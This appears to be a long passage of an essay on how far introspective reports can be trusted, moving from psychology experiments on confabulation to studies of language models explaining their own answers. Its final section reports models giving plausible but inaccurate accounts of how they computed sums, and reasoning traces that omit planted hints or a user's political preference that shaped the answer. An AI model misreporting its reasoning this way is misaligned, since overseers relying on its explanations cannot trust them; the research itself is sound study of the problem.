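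The men reading Tolstoy were also asked what they had been thinking about, and on average they named something related to the text only about 7 per cent of the time. Sayette and colleagues describe them as fully conscious of whatever had distracted them. If that is right, self-intimation is false, since a person can consciously think about supper without judging that she is doing so. This is a better counterexample than Armstrong's driver, who can't say what he was experiencing on the road. It also supports James, who needed this gap between having a state and knowing about it, but it is not evidence that the thought of supper was unconscious.

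However, in research on "mind blanking", which Thomas Andrillon and colleagues reviewed in 2025, people interrupted by a probe sometimes say that nothing was in their mind, or nothing they can report. They may have had no thought, or they may have had one but failed to attend to it, remember it or put it into words. So we can't assume that everyone who loses track of a book is conscious of something else.

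The man in the cinema could have been in either condition for much of the film. Neither is the same as being bored, but people may infer boredom from them. In an experiment by Robin Damrad-Frye and James Laird (1989), students listened to a recorded article while a television played in the next room. They reported the most boredom when the television was so quiet that they barely noticed it. They apparently blamed the article for their lapses of attention, whereas when the television was loud they could blame the noise. The man may similarly conclude that he has been bored for an hour because he has noticed that his attention kept leaving the film, and boredom is a sensible explanation. He need not have felt bored for the whole hour, either consciously or unconsciously.

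### Emotions without feelings

The psychologists Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge went further in *Unconscious Emotion* (2004), arguing that people can have an emotional reaction and be unable to find any feeling of it even when they look. In experiments with Julie Wilbarger, they showed people a happy, neutral or angry face for about a sixtieth of a second and then a neutral face that hid it. The participants only had to say whether the face they saw was a man's or a woman's. Afterwards they rated their feelings and tried a new fruit drink.

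The hidden faces did not change how people rated their mood, either on a scale from bad to good or on a list of particular emotions. But thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In a second experiment, thirsty people who took one sip of the drink said they would pay about twice as much for it after happy faces as after angry ones. Winkielman and Berridge concluded that the faces had caused a positive or negative reaction that changed what people did without changing how they felt. They also noted that infants born without most of the cortex still make different expressions at sweet and bitter tastes. They took this as evidence that basic emotional reactions may not need the parts of the brain that many people associate with conscious feeling.

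These results are much better evidence for an unconscious state than mind-wandering is. The reader can say that she was thinking about supper once someone asks, whereas the drinkers found no change in their feelings when asked directly. The result could still come from a change in mood too small for the scales to detect, a worry critics also had about the hidden numbers. But it is at least the right kind of evidence, because people looked for the feeling when it should have been there.

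Whether the state should be called an emotion is a separate question. Elsewhere in the *Principles*, James defined an emotion as the feeling of bodily changes as they happen, so for him an unfelt emotion is a contradiction. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has similarly argued that we should keep words like "fear" for conscious feelings and use other terms for the brain circuits that detect and respond to danger. One could say that the happy faces made the drink more attractive by changing some process in the brain, without calling that process an emotion. Winkielman and Berridge can answer that the process did much of what a good mood does, since it depended on whether the faces were pleasant and it made people value the drink more.

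Even if they are right, this does little to show that the man was unconsciously in love in March. An unconscious love lasting several weeks would have to involve a particular person, a memory of what she said at dinner and a wish to see her again. A brief push towards or away from a drink involves none of these, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a hidden emotional reaction can be so elaborate.

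### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

Attitudes towards groups of people last much longer than reactions to a face, and psychologists often describe some of them as unconscious. The best-known measure of these attitudes is the Implicit Association Test. In one version, people sort faces and words as quickly as they can, using one key for white faces and pleasant words and another for black faces and unpleasant words. Then the two groups of faces swap keys. Someone who is faster with the first pairing gets a score that indicates a preference for white people. Scores often differ from what people say about their attitudes, and many psychologists took this to show that people don't know their implicit attitudes.

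Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked participants to predict their scores on five such tests, each about a different social group, before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, with a typical correlation above 0.5 between a person's five predictions and their five scores. It made little difference whether the researchers had described the test as a measure of true attitudes or of associations learned from the culture, or how much experience participants already had with the test. Participants also predicted their own pattern of scores better than they could have by guessing how people in general would score.

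The participants might still have worked out their scores as an outsider would. A woman who knows her age, her politics and where she grew up can make a reasonable guess about her attitudes without introspecting. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi (2023) tested this in eight studies with about 8,000 people and a much wider range of topics. People predicted their scores far more accurately than observers who knew only their demographic details did. But accuracy varied greatly between people and between topics, and people's predictions followed their stated attitudes more closely than their implicit ones. Morris and Kurdi concluded that people probably combine inference with some real introspective access.

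These studies count against the claim that implicit attitudes are always hidden from introspection, but they don't show that the attitudes are conscious. A person who predicts she will be slower with one pairing may have noticed a slight unease when she looked at the faces. The unease would be conscious even if the attitude behind it were only a disposition to feel uneasy. Noticing such unease would explain why people can often predict a score they have never thought about.

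A study by Goedderz and Hahn (2022) fits this explanation. People were surprised to hear that a test had found them racially biased, but less so if they had first paid attention to their spontaneous reactions to photographs of people from different groups. They may have had such reactions for years without attending to them, or looking for the reactions may have made them stronger. The harsh reviewer could likewise notice what he feels when he opens the rival's next paper and reads the name. If he feels a pang, he will learn something about his jealousy that he could have learned last year, but he still won't know whether he felt one then.

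## How far people's introspective reports can be trusted

The harsh reviewer who says he feels a pang at his rival's name is giving an introspective report, and so is the woman who says she hears a buzz in B. James and his opponents both depended on such reports. James asked how far they can be trusted in chapter VII of the *Principles*, on the methods of psychology.

### Can a mind watch itself?

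The French philosopher Auguste Comte claimed that nobody can observe his own thinking. A thinker would have to split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watched, and Comte thought that one organ could not do both at once. He thought passions were a little easier to observe, because he believed they had a different organ, but he said that a strong passion leaves a person unfit to observe it. He also argued that someone who stops all mental work in order to observe his mind will find nothing happening there. Comte added that after two thousand years, the people who practiced introspection had not agreed on a single proposition.

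Mill answered that we can study a thought by memory the moment after we have had it, so we don't have to observe it while we are having it. James thought this answer contained most of the practical truth, but it concedes something to Comte. If we can name a feeling only after it is over, every introspective report describes the past, even if only a second ago, and can be wrong in the way memories can. James applied this even to "I feel tired". Saying it puts us in a new state, and he thought it takes away some of the tiredness.

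Brentano and Ueberweg claimed that people apprehend their own mental states with certainty. Ueberweg argued that a mental image exists only in the mind of the person who has it, so it has no original outside her mind that it could fail to match. Brentano thought that anyone who doubted whether his inner states were as he apprehended them would have nothing certain left on which to base any doubt. James replied that a psychologist must name, compare and classify his states as well as have them, and that people make mistakes when they do this with anything.

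A German writer, J. Mohr, tried to defend introspection by pointing to its record. Our senses sometimes deceive us, he said, but nobody has ever thought that he was not angry and then found that he had been. James thought this was the right kind of argument, but that the record was worse than Mohr believed. The man who discovers his jealousy seems to be the kind of case that Mohr said never occurs. Even if reports of strong feelings can be trusted, James asked who can be sure of the order of feelings that pass very quickly, or how much of seeing a chair comes from the eye and how much from what one already knows about chairs. He also admitted that the controversy over mind-stuff would end if introspection could show whether feelings that seem elementary really are. That admission weakens both sides, because his opponents can't find the hidden parts of a smooth tone by introspection and James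 can't use it to confirm that there are none.

He concluded that introspection is difficult, as all observation is, and that the only safeguard is for later observations to correct earlier ones until they all fit together. He allowed that prompt reports are probably very reliable when the feeling begins before the person names it and is still there afterwards. But introspection differs from other observation because nobody else can look at my anger, as they could at a chair I had misdescribed. Corrections have to come from what people do, from experiments, and from what the same person says on other occasions.

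### The psychologist's fallacy

James describes two varieties of the psychologist's fallacy, the phonetics teacher's mistake of reading her own knowledge into her pupil's sensation. In the first, the psychologist assumes that another person knows an object in the same way he does. A father watching his small daughter look at the clock may suppose that she sees, as he does, that it is ten past four, when she may see only two hands and a ring of numbers. In the second, the psychologist assumes that a mental state must be aware of itself as he is aware of it. The father knows that his daughter's fear of a dog is fear, and that it began when another dog bit her, but her fear may include neither piece of knowledge.

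People can make the same mistake about themselves, as the man in March does if he concludes that his February feeling must secretly have contained what he now knows about it. But the earlier feeling was not necessarily simple. James noticed that when we have no word for something in our minds, we easily suppose that nothing is there. So an observer can read too much into a state because he knows a lot about it, or leave too much out because the person who had it could not describe it.

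Edward Titchener, an English psychologist who ran a laboratory at Cornell University, warned his students against a related mistake. In *The Schema of Introspection* (1912), he described the "stimulus error", in which someone asked to describe a sensation describes its cause instead. Some of his colleagues called introspection worthless because observers who saw a very brief flash of letters reported letters that were not on the card. Titchener replied that the observer's task was to describe what the flash was like for her, and that she could do this completely correctly even if she was completely wrong about the card. This is a fair point, but it rules out the easiest way to catch a bad report, which is to compare it with the card. Titchener agreed that such descriptions could be mistaken, so he needed another way to find out when they were.

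### Thoughts without images

Soon after 1900, psychologists at Würzburg in Germany gave trained observers a task, such as deciding whether they understood a difficult remark, and immediately afterwards asked them to describe everything that had gone through their minds. The observers often reported a thought with no picture, word or sensation in it. Angell wrote in *Imageless Thought* that a considerable number of his colleagues also believed that much of our thinking goes on without any images we can discern. Titchener disagreed. He thought careful observers could resolve such thoughts into images and faint bodily sensations, and his observers at Cornell reported finding these.

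Costall (2006), in *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, argues that this quarrel is weaker evidence against introspection than textbooks suggest when they treat it as the end of the method, as they often do. Scientists in every field disagree about observations without giving up observing. He also points out that the observers within each group agreed with each other, though we should expect the same agreement if each laboratory had taught its observers what to find. The groups may also have learned different rules for describing similar experiences. Titchener wanted descriptions in terms of elementary processes. By his standard, an observer who said "I was wondering whether the remark was true" had told him what she was thinking about but had not yet described the experience. At Würzburg, her answer might have counted as a description of a thought.

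Russell Hurlburt, an American psychologist who has spent decades interviewing people about their experience, thinks the observers in this dispute agreed about imageless thought, as *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy* argues. If so, the disagreement was mainly among the professors, over what the reports meant. According to *Imageless Thought* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, Hurlburt went back to the old reports because he had found imageless thoughts with his own method and did not want psychologists to dismiss them.

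Some observers may also have had images when others had none. Costall quotes the psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn, who suggested in a review of John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, that some minds might have as few images as Watson supposed all minds to have. Psychologists now call having little or no mental imagery "aphantasia". The dispute about aphantasia has revived the tenth proof in a new form. Chang and colleagues claimed to have found "imageless imagery" in the brains of people with aphantasia, which would fit the suggestion that these people have mental images unconsciously. *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* (2025) disputes this reading of the brain data. Reports from people with aphantasia who say they see nothing in their mind's eye can't settle the matter, because both sides accept that they experience no image.

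Albert Michotte, a Belgian psychologist who had used the Würzburg method himself, raised what seems the most damaging objection, that an observer who looks back and reports no image may have had one and missed or forgotten it. Michotte lost faith in the method and turned to other subjects for several years. His objection applies to reports that something was absent, and to reports meant to list everything an experience contained. It is no reason to doubt an observer who says she was thinking about a remark.

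### The stockings and the wrong face

Titchener said that introspection describes conscious processes but does not reveal what causes them. Yet people readily explain why they did something, such as buying a coat. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that when people explain their own responses this way, they may have little or no direct access to the process that produced them.

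In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, shoppers compared pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned the position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior by judging what would be a plausible cause, as they would for a stranger. On this account, people are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A correct explanation is therefore not enough to show introspection, because a good guess would also be correct.

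The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a shopper says she chose the last pair because it felt softest. If she looked at the pairs from left to right, the last one may really have felt softest to her, perhaps because it was freshest in her mind. She would then be right about why she chose it, and unaware only of why it felt softest. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics who rely on this case have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. Early critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people can't report.

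Confabulation is harder to deny in the experiment reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand people the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 trials (13 per cent). Including people who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were very different than when they were similar.

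Some people then explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had, which can't have been their reason for choosing. Someone who had picked a blonde might say, for example, that he liked her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the photograph they now held. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations no less confident, detailed or emotional than the rest.

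Johansson told the BPS *Digest*, a news service of the British Psychological Society, that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people saw the switch and were too polite to mention it. The effect is not limited to strangers' faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) describes secretly swapping samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them. The participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

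The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that a person can sincerely offer an invented reason for a choice and notice nothing odd about it. So the fact that an explanation feels like a memory of one's reasons is poor evidence that it is one. But the experiment doesn't support the radical reading they mention, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful explanation is the exception that needs proof. Invented explanations may look just like true ones, but we can't infer from this how common they are. People in the experiment also had to explain a choice they had not made, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. And someone who looks at the face in his hand and says "I like her eyes" may be telling the truth about what he likes now, while wrongly assuming that it explains what he did a few seconds ago.

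### What people know about how they chose

To find out how often people are right, one needs an independent measure of how they decided. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, obtained one from the choices themselves. Their participants made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. On the textbook model of such choices, a person gives each home a value

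V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is how the home scores on one attribute and each w is how much the person cares about that attribute, and then takes the home with the higher value.

Suppose one home scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, another scores 0.3 and 0.9, and they are otherwise alike. A woman who gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchens a weight of 0.20 values the first at 0.415 and the second at 0.405, so she narrowly prefers the first. If she cared equally about both attributes, she would clearly prefer the second. A computer model can estimate her weights quite well from a hundred such choices, but it also has to allow for shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the rest. Only about 40 per cent of the participants used the full textbook method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they had probably misjudged people's accuracy.

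Morris and colleagues then asked people how much they had cared about each attribute. In two studies of homes, the average correlation between a person's stated weights and the estimated ones was 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a study of choices between real films it was 0.57. Many people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but when those people were excluded the figures were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at saying which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

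These results surprised specialists. Of 147 decision scientists and others in the field who predicted the correlation for homes, none guessed higher than 0.80. The average guess was 0.44 overall and 0.32 among senior professors.

Nisbett and Wilson could reply that people had worked out their weights by thinking back over their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for guessing the weights accurately. These observers did fairly well, but their average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants seem to have known something that the observers could not learn from the choices alone. It might have been general self-knowledge, such as "I could never live in a small flat". Morris and colleagues think this can't explain the whole difference, since people with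 more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they accept that they have not ruled it out.

Another explanation would also give people privileged access to how they chose, but would involve little introspection. The experimenters had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Someone who makes a hundred similar choices may well settle on a policy, such as taking the bigger home unless the kitchen is dreadful. Later she can report the policy because she adopted it, much as she can report what she promised to do. Her reports would then be reliable for choices she makes by a policy, but we would learn little from them about how she came to prefer one face to another in two seconds.

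People's reports of what matters to them are less accurate when the choices are messier. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents rated how important various features of a school were to them, and these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the weights that their choices implied. If the parents had followed their stated weights, they would have chosen a different school about 16 per cent of the time.

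People also know something about their own biases. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks designed to produce eleven well-known biases, including the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. They then asked participants whether and how each bias had influenced them. The answers correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, which is well above zero but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

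Psychologists have generally assumed that people cannot introspect visual biases. In *Introspecting visual biases* (2026), Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips report that people who underestimated the number of dots in a brief display tended to say, correctly, that their estimate was too low. In two other experiments, on a size illusion and on the last position of a moving fish, people could tell to some extent which way they had erred on each trial. But a person might notice an error by making a second estimate and comparing it with her first. She would then know which way she had erred without introspecting the process that misled her.

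### Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt on single moments

Most of these experiments concern reasons and influences, but Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are also often badly wrong about what they are currently experiencing, even when they reflect carefully and have no reason to deceive themselves. In one of his examples, many people believe that they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. If they keep their eyes fixed straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they are usually surprised by how near the centre it must come before they can tell what card it is. He concluded, against the tradition of Descartes, that we know the desk in front of us better than we know our experience of it.

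The card demonstration shows that people overestimate how much they can identify at the edge of their vision. They may still have been right about how the edge looked to them, since "clear" might have meant only that nothing there seemed blurred or missing. But this is only a weak defense of introspection, because if people can't say whether they meant this or meant that they could identify details there, their first report was less informative than they thought.

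Hurlburt agrees that people are unreliable when they generalise about their inner lives. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990), he argued that the most accurate reports are about single moments. His participants carry a beeper like the one Schwitzgebel used to ask about shoes, and discuss each sampled moment with an interviewer soon afterwards. Hurlburt thinks the interviewer must help them set aside their assumptions about what they will find, and that they must repeat the exercise over several days, because most people are bad at it at first. Hurlburt and Heavey (2015) argue that questionnaires only appear to investigate momentary experience. Someone who answers the question "How often do you talk to yourself?" is summing up months of her life, and may be repeating what she believes about herself.

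Using a beeper fits advice that James quotes from Wundt, to use experiences that come unexpectedly and to rely on memory rather than on watching oneself. It also fits a distinction that Titchener took from the psychologist G. E. Müller, between conscious states that arise freely and those that arise because someone intends to observe them. Müller held that we can't simply assume that what is true of the second kind is true of the first.

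With this method, Hurlburt found the kind of thought that Cornell and Würzburg had disagreed about. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) describes definite thoughts that people experience without words or images. A woman might wonder whether her friend will bring his car or his truck without experiencing any words for the question or a picture of either vehicle. According to *How to Study Our Inner Selves* (2009), Hurlburt still hesitated to generalise after hundreds of interviews, except to say that the basic make-up of inner life differs a great deal from one person to another.

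Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt tested their disagreement by interviewing the same young woman about her samples and arguing over her answers. Schwitzgebel trusted her more about the broad topic of her thoughts than about their finer features, and this seems right. A few days of interviews may clear away a person's assumptions, or may teach her the interviewer's. If she finds something that contradicts what she expected, that is some evidence that she didn't learn it from the interviewer, though the interviewer may have expected it. Michotte's objection also remains, since the woman who found no words in her thought about the truck may have had a faint word or two that were gone by the time she looked. Morris and colleagues had a record of people's choices, but nobody has an independent record of this woman's experience to compare with her report.

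Whether to believe an introspective report therefore depends heavily on what it is about.

| Report | How far to trust it | How it can go wrong | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong present feeling: "I'm in pain" | Far, as to there being a feeling; less as to its exact name | Naming the feeling may weaken it, or the person may choose the wrong word | Whether she says the same a moment later, and whether she acts accordingly |
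| An unattended feeling: "I felt my shoes all along" | Not very far | The question may produce the feeling, or she may have forgotten one that she had | A beep at an unexpected moment, though memory can still mislead her |
| An absence: "There was no image" | Less far than a report of something present | She may have missed a faint image, lost it at once, or been too cautious to mention it | Repeated samples, and tests that separate sensitivity from caution |
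| The parts of an experience: "There's a buzz in this B" | Fairly far for what she hears now; hardly at all for what she heard before she listened for it | Attention may change the experience, and she may read her knowledge of the sound into it | Matching the part to a separate tone, which shows what she can pick out now |
| A past state: "I was bored for an hour" | Fairly far for the last few seconds, much less for last month | She may forget, or reinterpret the past in the light of what came later | Notes or answers that she gave at the time |
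| A cause: "I chose it for the kitchen" | Fairly far when she weighed clear options deliberately; little when the influence was one she would not suspect | She may give a plausible reason instead of the real one | Experiments that vary the supposed cause, and a comparison with observers who see the same choices |

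## How language models explain their own answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also explain their answers when asked. A chatbot asked why it recommended one flat over another may reply fluently about the kitchen. As with the shoppers who praised the fabric of identical stockings, a fluent explanation is no evidence that the kitchen affected the recommendation. But researchers can record every number a model computes, change some of them, and run the model again from exactly the same point, which nobody can do with a shopper.

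### One token at a time

A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a pass, and the numbers the model computes during a pass are its activations. Activations depend on the text, but the model's parameters, the numbers its makers set by training, stay fixed while people use it.

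*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components of a language model as layers that process the information at each token's position and "attention" layers that move information between positions. Attention in this sense has little to do with a person's attention to a sound. The software normally stores the activations from earlier tokens, and a new pass can read them through the attention layers.

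When a user asks a language model how it reached its answer, the model produces the explanation in a second computation. This computation may use information left over from the first, or it may use only the visible words and what people usually say about such problems. We can't tell which from the explanation alone.

There is some evidence that later passes can use earlier activations as well as the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern representing bread to the activations just before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations. But Lindsey found such abilities highly unreliable,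 and the result doesn't show that models draw on their earlier activations when they explain an ordinary answer.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and Gurnee's group also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, adds two numbers. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and followed how the features affected one another.

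Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. The first led from features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The second led from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had looked up 6 + 9 in a memorised table. The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

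Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, since 6 + 9 did play a role, but it leaves out the rough sum, and they found no sign of carrying in the trace. They suggest that the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe carrying.

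In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, the model gave a plausible account that anyone could have given. An adult who sees at a glance that the answer is 95 might also describe carrying, because she learned it at school. She might also take "How did you get that?" as a request for a method the questioner could follow, and the model's reply is a good answer to that request.

The trace could be incomplete. The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the copy does not explain the attention layers, so they might have missed some carrying. But they also tested one of the features by changing it. The feature for 6 + 9 becomes active when the model reads a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and has to predict the year, apparently because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed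 to 1998, so the feature does contribute to sums. Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by a method rather like moving round a clock face.

### Hints that change the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text is more likely to be accurate than an explanation given afterwards, because the model processes it before answering and it can influence the answer. It can still leave out something else that affected the answer.

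To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 per cent.

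Young gave similar tests to twelve models whose parameters are public. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. They acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They did so least often for the supposed earlier answer (35.5 per cent) and most often for a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers (79.4 per cent). Because Young compared each hinted answer with a single unhinted one, a few of the switches may have been unrelated to the hint.

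The rates also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the increase came from more explicit hints, a broader standard and possibly changes to the model. In Young's cases involving the professor, a check that accepted any mention of his opinion passed 97.3 per cent, while a judge that required the reasoning to rely on his opinion passed only 53.9 per cent. So models nearly always mentioned his opinion, but often reasoned as if it had made no difference.

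Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, made this distinction central to their test. They gave fifteen models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics. Sometimes the evidence was a plain summary and sometimes raw material such as emails. It came either in the user's message or from a tool, for instance a search of the user's files. They then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to suit the answer to the user. If F is the proportion of answers that follow the user's preference, and V is the proportion of those whose reasoning states the decision, then the proportion that follow it without saying so is

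U = F(1 − V).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of these state the decision, then U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. All fifteen models stated the decision less often both when the evidence came from a tool and when they had to infer the preference from raw material. An answer can match a preference by coincidence, so Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

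The final answer usually contains even less than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning 55.4 per cent of the time and only in its answer 0.5 per cent of the time. Young found a similar gap and called it suppression. That word seems too strong, since Young's prompts asked the models to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

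*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint. This could happen if the professor's opinion led the model to think of a reason for choosing his option, and that reason then led to the answer. The model's explanation would be accurate, like that of the shopper who really did choose the stockings that felt softest. But it would leave out the professor's influence, which is the most useful fact for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

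These rates may not apply to the newest commercial models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report tests of this kind but run them differently, and no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

### Teaching a model to report its preferences

Planted hints test what a model mentions without being asked, which may be less than it could report. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini directly. Their method was similar to the one used in the study of people choosing between imaginary homes, which one of them, Adam Morris, had led.

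Researchers invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth buying a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller model on 50 choices by each chooser but never showed them the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for Macbeth and the others. The correlation between the reported weights and those implied by the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training on choices, the models' reports had almost no correlation with these weights, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

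Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the best figures for people. They also rose for new choosers whose preferences nobody had trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This last result is harder to interpret because those preferences came from the models' general beliefs about what such a person would want, and training may have made the models better at guessing from the same beliefs.

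None of this shows that the models observed themselves choosing. They gave their reports in separate conversations, so they had no activations from the earlier choices to read. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices may also have disposed the models to state the matching weights without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge. The model may know Macbeth's weights much as a person knows a policy she has adopted.

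A model that has learned the choices isn't automatically able to report the weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3, and tested it along the way. Early on, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report.

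To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose about equally well, but only one reported accurately. They measured how far each model used the same added parameters for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. This is evidence that in accurate models, a single stored preference helps to produce both the choice and the report. But the two groups' scores overlapped, and an accurate model with a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but has a separate source. Even a shared source doesn't show that a model observes how it chooses. A man's dislike of noise can lead him both to choose a quiet flat and to say that he hates noise, even if he never noticed how he chose.

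### Does a model explain itself better than others can?

A model's report about itself is evidence of privileged access only if it draws on information about the model that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training several models to answer questions about one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The questions were about what activates a given feature in Llama, how changing certain activations would affect its output, and whether removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change its answer. Researchers could already answer such questions from outside the model with existing tools, and the team used the tools' answers to train and score the models.

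On all three kinds of question, Llama-3.1-8B generally explained itself better than other models did. It scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own features, while a model of similar size from another family scored 70. A model from its own family with nearly nine times as many parameters scored 64, or 74 after the researchers trained it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77 on the same task. The advantage therefore seems to come from using the same internal format, which closely related models can share. That advantage is a weaker privilege than the one a person is supposed to have over her own pains.

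Li and colleagues also had to insert each feature into the model before asking about it, so its explanations were not about something it had just been doing. And training changes the model, so the explanations come from the changed model while the questions are about the model before training. Similarly, the woman's lesson may have changed how B sounded to her.

### Was the decoded feature an idea?

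When researchers find a feature for "the sum is near 92", there are three separate questions: whether someone can decode the information from the activations, whether the information affects the output, and whether the model can report it. The claim that the model had the idea of 92 and didn't know it, which is close to the tenth proof, treats these as one question.

Singh and colleagues give an example of information that researchers can decode but a model can't report. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short descriptions of actions, some of them wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. Researchers sorted the descriptions by a pattern in the model's activations, showed the model some of the sorted examples and asked it to sort others. It did well and appeared to be reporting on its own activations, but it could have succeeded by judging the actions, because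 the pattern largely separated wrong actions from harmless ones. Singh and colleagues then shuffled the labels used to find the pattern, which gave them an arbitrary pattern that they could still compute from the activations. When asked to sort by this pattern, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common answer.

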